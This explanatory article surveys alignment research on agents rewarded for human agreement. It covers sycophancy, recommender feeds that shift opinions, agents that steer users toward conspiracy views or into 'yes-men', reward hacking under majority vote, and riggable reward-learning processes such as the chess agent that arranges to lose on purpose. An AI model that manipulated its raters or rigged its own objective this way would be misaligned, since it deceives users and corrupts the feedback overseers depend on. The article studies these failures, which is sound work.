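# Agents That Change the Preferences They Serve When Rewarded for Agreement

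## What does it mean to reward an agent for agreement, and what can go wrong?

Developers train many artificial intelligence (AI) systems on human approval. Someone picks the better of two chatbot answers, or a group of people rates a text, and training adjusts the system to earn more favourable verdicts. This mostly makes the system more useful, but the system can also earn better verdicts by changing the opinions and wishes of the people judging it.

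### Agents, rewards and proxies

An agent is a system that chooses actions, and its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to outcomes or actions, and training looks for a policy that makes the total as high as possible. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they supply a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write r* for the function that scores outcomes as the designer would, and r̂ for the approximation that the agent optimises. An agent is reward hacking when it uses a loophole to score high on r̂ while doing badly on r*. Most published examples are benign, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, and designers can typically repair the objective.

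Agreement is a proxy too. Designers want helpful answers or fair compromises, and agreement is something they can count. It differs from most other proxies in one respect. A programming agent's proxy might be the number of tests its code passes, and the tests do not read the agent's messages. People do. If their preferences are influenceable, meaning that the agent's own actions can change them, then part of the measuring instrument lies within the agent's reach. (Repair gets harder as well, since a person whose mind the agent has changed will sincerely report that all is well.)

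### Where the agreement comes from

An agreement reward goes up when one person approves, or when several people or judges agree. The most familiar source is one person's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of outputs, record which one they choose, and train a neural network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model then supplies the reward while the chatbot trains. A developer could also use thumbs-up clicks directly as the reward. Either way, the system has an incentive to get positive feedback "by any means necessary", as the AI researcher Micah Carroll put it in a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*. One known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),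 the reward model comes to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views, and training the chatbot on those scores then amplifies the mirroring.

Other systems look for consensus among several people. Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social media platform X, publishes a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

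r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous this rater is, and f_u · f_n is the part of the rating explained by the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's slant. The remaining term, i_n, is how helpful the note is regardless of the rater's politics, and it serves as the helpfulness score. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed using a predicted i_n as the reward for training large language models (LLMs) to write notes. They warned that if helpfulness ratings track accuracy imperfectly, a model could become very good at writing persuasive but false notes, or could settle into a bland style that offends nobody. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field evaluation on X, found that LLM-written notes got better ratings than human-written notes from left-leaning,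 neutral and right-leaning raters, with the widest margin among neutral raters. We can't tell from such ratings alone whether a note is more accurate or more persuasive.

The agreement can also come from machines. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used a panel of AI judges to score answers, gave more weight to the confident judges, and excluded answers from the training update when the judges strongly disagreed. This method beat every individual judge they tried, while a plain average of the scores did not beat the best one.

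In one variant, the model votes on its own answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 answers to each problem, took the most common one as correct, and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science problems for a while, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846 it gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. On a question about dissolving sucrose, it worked out the right figure, 68.4 grams, but still gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because every other sample also ended in 0. The case involves no people, but it shows the mechanism clearly. The model's own answers determined which answer counted as correct, so each training step that changed the answers also changed the standard used to judge them.

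Agreement can still be a useful reward. In the same experiments, a model with extra mathematical pre-training improved under majority vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation of why this often works. On five models, they used the same samples to compute the training update from majority vote and the update from checked answers, and found that the two point in the same direction in expectation. This happens because wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions and cancel out over a large batch. The direction stayed the same when they flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, but not when they flipped the same share by a rule common to all problems. Errors that share a direction distort the update however large the batch is. Training on checked answers still produced better final results than majority vote.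 The study covered mathematics problems and had no human voters, but an agent that nudges many people the same way would produce errors that share a direction. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cautions more generally that consensus carries "no independent guarantee of correctness".

### Four ways to raise the score

In an invented example, five residents must decide what share of a town fund to spend on flood defences. Their ideal shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. An agent proposes a share and is rewarded for agreement, defined as 1 minus the mean distance between its proposal and the residents' ideal shares.

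The best proposal is 0.5. The distances are 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.4, their mean is 0.28, and agreement is 0.72. Moving the proposal in either direction brings it closer to two residents and further from three, so an agent can score above 0.72 only by changing the residents' preferences.

| What the agent does | Measured agreement | Agreement by the original ideal points |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes 0.9, residents unchanged | 0.60 | 0.60 |
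| Proposes 0.5, residents unchanged | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gets the residents at 0.1 and 0.2 to say "0.5", proposes 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Changes what those two believe, so that they favour 0.5, proposes 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Moves everyone to 0.9, proposes 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Improving the proposal, say from 0.9 to 0.5, is what the designers had in mind.

Changing what people report is nearly always a failure. For example, the agent might phrase its question so that disagreeing sounds unreasonable, and two residents might give in without changing their minds. The score would rise to 0.86, but nobody would be better off. The exception is when the original report was wrong because the question was confusing or the resident was shy. An agent that helps people say what they think is doing its job, even if measured agreement goes down as a result.

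Changing what people believe can help or harm them. Suppose the two residents wanted little spent because they mistakenly thought their street could not flood. If the agent shows them an accurate flood map and they move to 0.5, it has helped them, and their original ideal points are a poor standard for judging the result because they rested on a mistake. If the map is forged, the agent has deceived them, but the score is still 0.86. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how the person is influenced. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats manipulation as a harm in itself (process harm), even when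 it fails. If it succeeds and the new belief or behaviour goes against the person's interests, it also causes outcome harm.

An agent can also raise its reward by changing what people want. If it moves all five residents' ideal points to 0.9 and proposes 0.9, it scores a perfect 1.0. Measured by the residents' original ideal points, that outcome scores only 0.60, less than the plain compromise. Moving everyone to any single point and proposing that point also earns 1.0, but these outcomes score anywhere from 0.50 to 0.72 by the original ideal points. The reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the better outcomes in that range, so it will pick whichever point is easiest to push people towards.

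The change in the residents' preferences is clearly a failure by their original preferences, but a great success by their new ones. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation, partly by considering two further kinds of preference. People have meta-preferences, which are preferences about what they want. For example, someone may have a prejudice and wish to be rid of it. They also have preferences about how their preferences form, and may accept learning but reject subliminal tricks. A change that satisfies both kinds is hard to call a failure, though there is a separate dispute about whether to rely on the person's judgment from before or after the change. The agreement reward does not depend on whether a change satisfies either kind of preference or is manipulative.

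### Influence and manipulation

Influence, in the broad sense, is any difference between how people's preferences develop with the agent and how they would have developed without it. Manipulation is narrower, and researchers don't agree on how to define it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing definitions by incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

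An agent has an incentive to influence a person if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. We can check for this incentive by drawing the causal paths from the agent's actions to its reward. If a path passes through some feature of the person, such as their mood or preferences, the agent has what researchers call an instrumental control incentive over that feature. The agent may still not act on the incentive, because it had too little data or training or because it has little power over people.

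Intent matters because of that gap. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour bears on its objective, and they make no claim about machine minds. Their criterion separates a system that reliably does something manipulative from one that does it once, by accident, while trying random actions.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. When the person knows, Carroll and colleagues call the attempt persuasion if the person assents and coercion if they do not. They think covertness is the criterion most likely to be a prerequisite for manipulation.

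Harm is the hardest criterion to settle. One proposal compares how the person fares with how they would have fared had the system not acted. But people change without any system's help, and somebody must decide whether the alternative to a news feed, for example, is a random feed, a competitor's feed, or no feed. Some apparent manipulation is also not clearly harmful. Changing the default on an organ donor form exploits people's inertia but may save lives. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this question by including harm in their definition. Some researchers have suggested dropping the harm criterion and treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe. The objection seems right, and it means that banning all intentional influence would rule out useful systems.

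In voting theory, "manipulation" has a different meaning, which is that voters misreport their preferences to get a better result. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for a robot that watches several people act, infers what each of them wants, and then acts for the group. Suppose the agent in the flood example proposed the average of the reported points, which is also 0.5. The resident at 0.8 could report 1.0 and raise the proposal to 0.54. Proposing the median removes this incentive, but only because the residents' preferences are simple distances along a line. For the general case, the paper adapts a 1973 theorem by Allan Gibbard. If people care mostly about what the robot does after watching them, any deterministic rule that gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what the others do must either allow just two possible outcomes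 or let one person decide.

Rules that reward truthful reporting can discourage a resident who wants 0.8 from lying about it. They don't stop the agent from shifting the resident's preference to 0.9, because the resident then reports 0.9 honestly.

### Where the worry came from

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of this worry in *Human Compatible* (2019), writing about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He argued that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like, because it is easier to find things a predictable user will click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he wrote as if this were already happening and the resurgence of fascism were one of the consequences.

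At the time this was conjecture. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (April 2021), the forum user zdgroff quoted the passage and asked for evidence. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubted that existing ones did, because any gain from making people more predictable would surely be undetectable amid the noise and much smaller than the gain from showing them what they already liked. Nobody who replied gave a direct demonstration. One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that people click on extreme content, so the algorithm serves it, and some of them become more extreme as a side effect. Another thought it didn't matter whether the algorithm radicalises anyone "intentionally" if changing users happens to be a good way to do well in training.

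*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides newer and better evidence for part of Russell's claim, that a feed can move opinions. The researchers randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, although earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effect. The experiment doesn't settle whether the feed moves opinions because changed users produce more clicks. The commenter who preferred the simpler explanation had proposed testing this by asking whether training would still select an algorithm that serves as much extreme content if such content did not make anyone more predictable.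 The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

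## Why does it pay such an agent to change what people want?

Russell's argument about clicks is one case of a more general argument, which doesn't depend on social media, extreme politics or predictable users. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong sets it out in a few lines in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. Suppose designers want an agent to satisfy human preferences but don't know in advance which goal people will turn out to hold. They might write the instruction conditionally: for each possible goal u, maximise u if the human agrees to it. The agent's reward is then a sum over all the candidate goals:

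R = Σ_u (1 if the human agrees to u, otherwise 0) × (score on u)

Rewarding an agent for agreement works as the designers intended as long as the agent can't influence what people agree to. If it can, it earns the most reward by getting them to agree to whichever goal it can score highest on.

Suppose an agent can get people to agree to either of two goals, and the most it can score is 10 on the first and 1 on the second. It will seek agreement to the first. If a designer multiplies every score on the second goal by 20, the best achievable score on it becomes 20, and the agent promotes the second goal instead. The people are the same, and the second goal still ranks outcomes in the same order. Adding 15 to every score on the second goal would also flip the agent's choice. An agent with no influence over people would act identically in both versions, provided it finds out which goal they hold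 before it has to act, because the best way to pursue a goal doesn't depend on the units. So the choice of units, which designers might make without a thought, determines what the agent will try to make people want. Researchers call a process for learning people's goals riggable if its expected result depends on the agent's policy.

Armstrong hoped to turn this oddity into a test. He suggested that in an honest process, the values people end up with shouldn't depend sensitively on small details of the agent's reward, so if rescaling one goal changes those values, something is wrong. The test catches an agent that produces "engineered fanatics", people it has turned into supporters of one particular goal, because a different scaling would produce different fanatics. But Armstrong conceded that the test fails if the agent turns people into yes-men, who agree to anything it suggests. Yes-men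 are useful under almost any scaling, so the outcome would look stable and the agent would pass. Yes-men also seem more useful than fanatics to an agent rewarded for agreement, because they will approve of whatever it proposes later.

Armstrong (2017), in *Hacking humans*, separates three meanings of an AI "hacking" a person: getting them to take a specific action, changing their values, or overwhelming their independence until they are little more than a part of the AI. Fanatics have changed values, and yes-men are closer to having lost their independence. *Rationalising humans* argues that a value-learning agent would, if it could, turn an imperfectly rational person into a perfect maximiser of the goal they already have, by surgery if necessary.

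### A model with changing preferences

In practice people change gradually, and an agent's early actions affect how they judge its later ones. Armstrong's formula treats agreement as all or nothing, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this gradual process.

Their starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and collects a reward R(s, a, s′). It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, and H is its horizon. A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person can be in. Each θ in Θ comes with its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function covers the person as well as the world:

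T(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The agent's action at step t can therefore change both the situation and the standard by which the person will judge the next step.

A cognitive state includes anything about the person that affects their verdict, so beliefs and moods count along with preferences. Carroll and colleagues would rather not call a change of belief a change of reward function, but existing methods for learning rewards from human feedback can't reliably separate the two. R_θ therefore stands for whatever such a method would learn from the person in state θ. In the flood example, an accurate map, a forged map and a direct change in what residents want would all change θ.

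With several reward functions in play, somebody has to decide which of them scores each step. The most familiar choice is real-time reward, which judges each step by the preferences the person holds at that step:

U_RT = Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

A recommender system that maximises total clicks does roughly this, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. This objective is one of eight candidates in the paper.

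To make influence precise, Carroll and colleagues take as their baseline an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the agent does nothing at every step. Write ξ_θ for the whole sequence of cognitive states (θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_H−1), and P(ξ_θ | π) for the probability of each sequence under policy π. The policy influences the person if

P(ξ_θ | π) ≠ P(ξ_θ | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every policy optimal under that objective. If at least one optimal policy doesn't influence what people want, there is no influence incentive by this definition, although training could still find an optimal policy that does.

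This is broader in one way than the instrumental control incentive, which requires that the agent gain reward by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded only for acting randomly. If its random actions happen to change people, every optimal policy influences them, even though the influence earns no reward. Carroll and colleagues deliberately count such side effects, since an accidental change in what people want could be as bad as any other.

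A news feed also has no obvious baseline. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a feed that ranks by upvotes would probably show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### The conspiracy example

Their main example has a user called Bob and a system that can either do nothing or show him conspiracy content. Showing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system then does nothing for a step, he goes back to his natural state. His rewards depend on which state he is in:

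| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Under real-time reward, the agent loses 100 for the first exposure, because Bob is still in his natural state when he judges it. The agent then gains 100 for every later exposure, because Bob has become a conspiracy theorist and judges them as one.

| Horizon | Total if the system never shows it | Total if the system always shows it |
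|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

Influence is more rewarding from the third step onwards, and no mixture of the two actions does better. (An appendix to the paper lists influence as optimal at every horizon, which is inconsistent with the arithmetic.) The system doesn't need any view about conspiracy theories to arrive at this policy. The way Bob changes is just another regularity in its environment, like the time of day he logs on.

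We can also score each policy by the preferences of a single version of Bob throughout. Over three steps, constant exposure scores −300 by natural Bob's preferences and 300 by the conspiracy theorist's, while inaction scores 30 and −300, respectively. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have. Here, whoever picks the policy has to side with one Bob or find some way to weigh the two. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that alignment is underdetermined until someone specifies which of the evolving preferences should count.

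Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's case with a second one that has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired she rates a nudge at −100, but it leaves her energised, and in that state she rates nudges at 100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, even if they would listen to natural Bob in the first case. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no general formula applied to the numbers can give priority to both natural Bob's preferences and energised Diana's.

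Someone committed to real-time reward could reply that turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is best if the numbers are right. This assumes that rewards can be added up across time and that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other. Both assumptions are contested. Saying that natural Bob should have reported a loss greater than 100 if he minded so much doesn't help either. If he increases his reported loss in response to what his later self would gain, the conspiracy theorist can raise his own figures too, and both can keep doing so without end.

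Another of their examples shows the problem with comparing scores across states. In the original state, the person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the influenced state, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction, so there is no normative ambiguity. Yet over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours influence at every step but the last, though neither version of the person prefers it. The second reward function is the first with 20 added to each score, so Armstrong's point about units applies again. The extra 20 may reflect that the person really is happier in the influenced state, but it could equally be that people in that state rate everything higher.

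An agent can also change what people want without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game where each soup takes three onions and one plate. The person gets a small bonus for doing whichever task they like, and doing a task makes them like it more. Someone who likes only onions can collect three bonuses per soup, while someone who likes only plates can collect one. A robot that maximises real-time reward may therefore block the plates until someone who likes plates gives up and starts carrying onions. The person comes to enjoy onions, and the robot's total reward rises.

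### What a long horizon guarantees

Bob's case depends on the particular numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result, Theorem 1. It assumes a finite, deterministic DR-MDP in which the person can have only two reward functions, θ_old, which they start with, and θ_new. The change to θ_new is permanent and happens only if the agent takes a specific influence action in a specific state that it can reach.

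Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step when the agent follows policy π, starting from state s with the person in θ. Let s_0 be the initial state and s* the state immediately after the influence action. The theorem's condition is that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s*, θ_new) − max r̄(π_old, s_0, θ_old) > ε

where the maximum is over every policy π_old that never changes the person. If this holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

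The agent loses reward once, when it first influences the person, and benefits from the influence forever. Bob doesn't quite fit the theorem, because he recovers when the system stops, but suppose his change were permanent. The average reward would then be 100 per step with influence and 10 without. After one step the influencing policy is 110 points behind. It gains 90 points at each later step, so it is 20 behind after two steps and 70 ahead after three. If the first exposure lost the agent a million points instead of 100, the influencing policy would still take the lead after a little over 11,000 steps. The time the agent spends getting into position to influence the person doesn't matter in the long run either, because a fixed number of early steps doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps.

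Carroll and colleagues finish the proof by comparing the influencing policy with each policy that does not influence the person. For each comparison, there is a horizon beyond which the influencing policy always earns more reward. A finite model has only finitely many non-influencing policies, so beyond the largest of these horizons, no non-influencing policy is optimal.

Influence is guaranteed to be optimal at all sufficiently long horizons only if its average reward is strictly higher than that of leaving the person alone. In a case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence earns 1 at every step, while leaving the person alone earns almost nothing at first and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Both long-run averages are 1, and influence is optimal at every odd horizon but at no even one.

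The theorem also assumes that distant rewards count at full value. Many systems instead discount them, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. A large enough loss at the start can then outweigh an endless series of gains, so even an agent with an unlimited horizon may have no reason to influence anyone. In the permanent version of Bob's case, influence increases the total discounted reward if γ is above 0.55. With the million-point loss, it does so only if γ is above roughly 0.9999.

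### Is a shorter horizon safer?

The theorem seems to be a reason to use short horizons, and some researchers had already argued for them on similar grounds. Others had found that an agent can have an incentive to influence people even with a horizon of one step, or had suggested making horizons longer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects of horizon length.

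A short horizon limits what the agent can learn to do. If turning someone into a fanatic takes 50 steps, an agent that trains on 10-step episodes can't do this during training, so it can't learn that this increases its reward. The same limit applies to benign influence, such as teaching a difficult concept over many lessons.

A short horizon can also remove the incentive to influence people. The system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist in one step, but with a horizon of two steps it doesn't have time to make up the reward it loses by doing so.

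The remaining effect goes the other way, because a short horizon can leave out the later losses that influence causes. Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary news earns the system a reward of 2 per visit and a clickbait headline earns 3, but that after clickbait the user trusts the feed less and every later visit earns only 1. A system with a horizon of one visit will always choose clickbait. Over three visits, starting with clickbait earns 5 and sticking to news earns 6, so a system with the longer horizon does better not to mislead the user at the start. The best plan earns 7 by serving news twice and clickbait on the last visit, when the loss of trust falls outside the horizon. Carroll and colleagues find the same last-step clickbait in their version of the example. It disappears if the system plans afresh at every visit and looks at least one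 visit ahead, because the current visit is then never the last one in its plan.

YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and according to Carroll and colleagues this worked. A longer horizon can only help if the harm eventually shows up in the reward, for instance because disappointed users leave. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, note that the classical model of content selection ignores the possibility that users leave. If users regret what they watched but keep clicking, the harm won't show up in the reward however long the horizon is.

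Lengthening the horizon may also replace one problem with another. Carroll and colleagues imagine designers who extend a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait, but in doing so give it enough time to discover how to make users addicted. The same kind of influence can also become optimal and then stop being optimal as the horizon grows. In one constructed case, the agent loses 10 points on each of the first two steps of influence, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefit wears off, while inaction earns 1 per step. Influence is optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15.

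So shortening the horizon removes influence that takes too long to carry out or to be rewarded, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. It can also create an incentive for influence whose downsides appear late. Sycophancy is rewarded immediately, since a chatbot can infer a user's views from the question and flatter the user in the answer they are about to rate, without planning beyond that answer.

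Shortening the horizon also makes the agent less capable, because it stops learning to make sacrifices now for results later. *MONA* (2025) proposes that the agent choose each action only for that action's own reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how good the action looks for the long run. The foresight then comes from the overseer, and the agent has no reason to spend several steps changing someone to collect more reward later. But it can still try to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

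A system's effective horizon may also be longer than its designers think. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked whichever video had the highest predicted watch time over the whole session. That prediction depends on what the user will do after the video and what the system will recommend next. Engineers deploy the system, record how long sessions last, retrain the predictor on those records and deploy it again. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard method for finding the best long-horizon policy. If the predictions are accurate enough and users' behaviour stays stable, the loop converges on what a system planning over the whole session would do. Real recommenders meet neither condition perfectly, and they also re-rank and filter their results, so nobody knows how close they get to that optimum. Still, the longest time span in the metrics a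 recommender optimises is a better guide to its effective horizon than the number of steps it looks ahead.

### Does the argument apply to real systems?

The argument assumes that the agent can influence people's preferences. If those preferences develop in the same way whatever the agent does, a longer horizon changes nothing. Social media feeds probably do have some influence, since political opinions shifted in the randomised experiment on X, but a slight shift in opinion is a much smaller change than turning people into fanatics or yes-men.

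The agent also has to learn during training that influencing people raises its reward. A policy can be optimal in a model without any training process ever finding it, which gives real force to zdgroff's doubt about recommender systems. *Advantage Amplification* (2019) describes how changes in the quality and number of ads slowly alter people's tendency to click over a period of months. A recommender's influence on its users can play out over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, and the long-term effect of any single recommendation is often tiny next to differences in immediate reward, so a learning algorithm has to detect a faint signal in a lot of noise. This difficulty may not last, because the cumulative effect is valuable to the platform and the paper is about how to help systems learn from it. Chatbots face an easier learning problem, because the attempt to influence someone and that person's verdict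 can both happen in one conversation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that language models learned to identify manipulable users even when these made up only 2% of a simulated population.

The agent must also gain more from influencing someone than it loses in the process. The theorem assumes the most important part of this, that the agent can earn more per step, on average, from the changed person than from the original one. Whether that's true of any real group of people is an empirical question. Russell's remark about predictable users is a conjecture that it is true of people who click on things, but it could easily be false elsewhere. If Bob became so bitter as a conspiracy theorist that he rated everything at −100, the system would never gain by converting him.

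The theorem also doesn't specify how long "sufficiently long" is, and in a real system the required horizon could exceed any that designers use, or the time users stay. Real people have more than two sets of preferences. Their preferences change at random and sometimes change back, which could force the agent to repeat the same influence again and again. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the agent's designers know all the reward functions and how they change. They present their examples as proofs that failures can happen and don't estimate how often.

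The theorem's condition covers both good and bad influence. A maths tutor whose pupils come to enjoy algebra, and rate their lessons higher as a result, can satisfy it, and so can a system that turns its users into conspiracy theorists.

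## When can an agent steer the process that learns what people want?

Carroll and colleagues assume that an agent's designers already know every reward function a person could come to have. Usually nobody knows this, so the agent has to find out what people want, for instance by asking them, and it may be able to affect the answer. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who are entitled to enter. It checks whether users are entitled by asking for a password, "Fidelio". The bot can earn more by telling users the password and then asking them for it. The question still looks like an attempt to learn about the user, but the answer now depends on what the bot told them.

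### Learning a goal while acting on it

Designers often learn a reward function from people, then train the agent on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that does both at the same time, so an answer it gets early on affects how much reward it can get later.

Their agent takes n actions and receives an observation after each one, which produces a complete history, h_n = a_1 o_1 … a_n o_n. An environment μ determines how likely each observation is. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ, which gives each possible environment a probability. A learning process ρ turns a complete history into probabilities for the candidate reward functions, P(R | h_n, ρ). This definition is broad enough to include a rule under which the agent adopts whatever goal it last wrote down for itself.

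The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value

V(π) = Σ_h_n P(h_n | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) R(h_n)

Each history is scored by the reward function that history led the agent to adopt. The agent can therefore raise V either by doing better at a given goal or by bringing about a history that leads to an easier goal. Armstrong's sum over the goals people agree to had the same weakness.

### A child asks a parent about a career

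In the paper's running example, a child could become a banker or a doctor. The child's only decision is which parent to ask, and the child then adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is the easier goal. The child scores 10 by the banker reward function, R_B, and 1 by the doctor reward function, R_D.

Suppose first that the parents agree with each other, and that the child thinks they are equally likely to favour either career. The answer is then a fact about the family that the child can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be some rule η that gives probabilities for the reward functions in each environment, such that

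P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h_n, ξ)

On the right-hand side, the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in, so learning the goal is no different from learning any other fact.

Now suppose the parents make up their minds independently, and each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either of them, so choosing a parent doesn't shift the odds. To define this property, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions that a history might lead to, weighting each by its probability:

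e_ρ(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) R

A process is unriggable if, from every partial history h_m, the expected value of this average,

Σ_h_n P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) e_ρ(h_n)

is the same for every policy π. If it differs between policies, the process is riggable. For the independent parents it is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable.

It is still influenceable. Consider a family in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and suppose that some fact about the family determines the right career. If the child asks the mother, the child becomes certain of banking without knowing what the father thinks, so banking must be right in this family. If the child asks the father instead, the child becomes just as certain of medicine, so medicine must be right too. No fact about the family can satisfy both requirements, so the career the child settles on depends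 on which parent the child asks.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to R_B and a score of 10, while asking the father leads to R_D and a score of 1. The process is riggable because the child can pick the career by choosing which parent to ask.

| What the child believes beforehand | Asking the mother | Asking the father | The process is |
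|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career | Even odds | Even odds, same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents decide independently | Even odds | Even odds, perhaps a different answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

The child follows the same rule in every row, so designers can't tell whether a rule is safe by inspecting it alone. Its safety also depends on how people will respond to the agent. A small difference between the parents would make the process in the middle row riggable. If the mother were 51% likely to say "banker" and the father 50%, asking her would be worth 5.59 and asking him 5.50. Real answers vary with whom an agent asks and how it phrases the question, so most processes that rely on asking people are probably riggable to some degree.

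### Why unriggable is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. The agent plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. It earns 1 on heads if white wins, and 1 on tails if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that on heads it plays white but earns 1 if white doesn't win.

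Each goal still has a probability of one half after a swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap and then try to lose the chess game, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), the AI researcher Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with medical trials. He guessed that an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment with no effect on any individual, and an unriggable process is like a treatment with no effect on average. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect. Similarly, an agent might reverse who wants what without changing the share of people who want each thing.

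Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* proves a partial converse (Theorem 4). For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. Constructing it may require a larger set of environments, but does not change the probabilities of any observations. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

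The construction can produce some strange goals. With the independent parents, it assigns these reward functions:

| What the parents would say | Reward function in the construction |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D |
| One of each | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D |
| Both "doctor" | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B |

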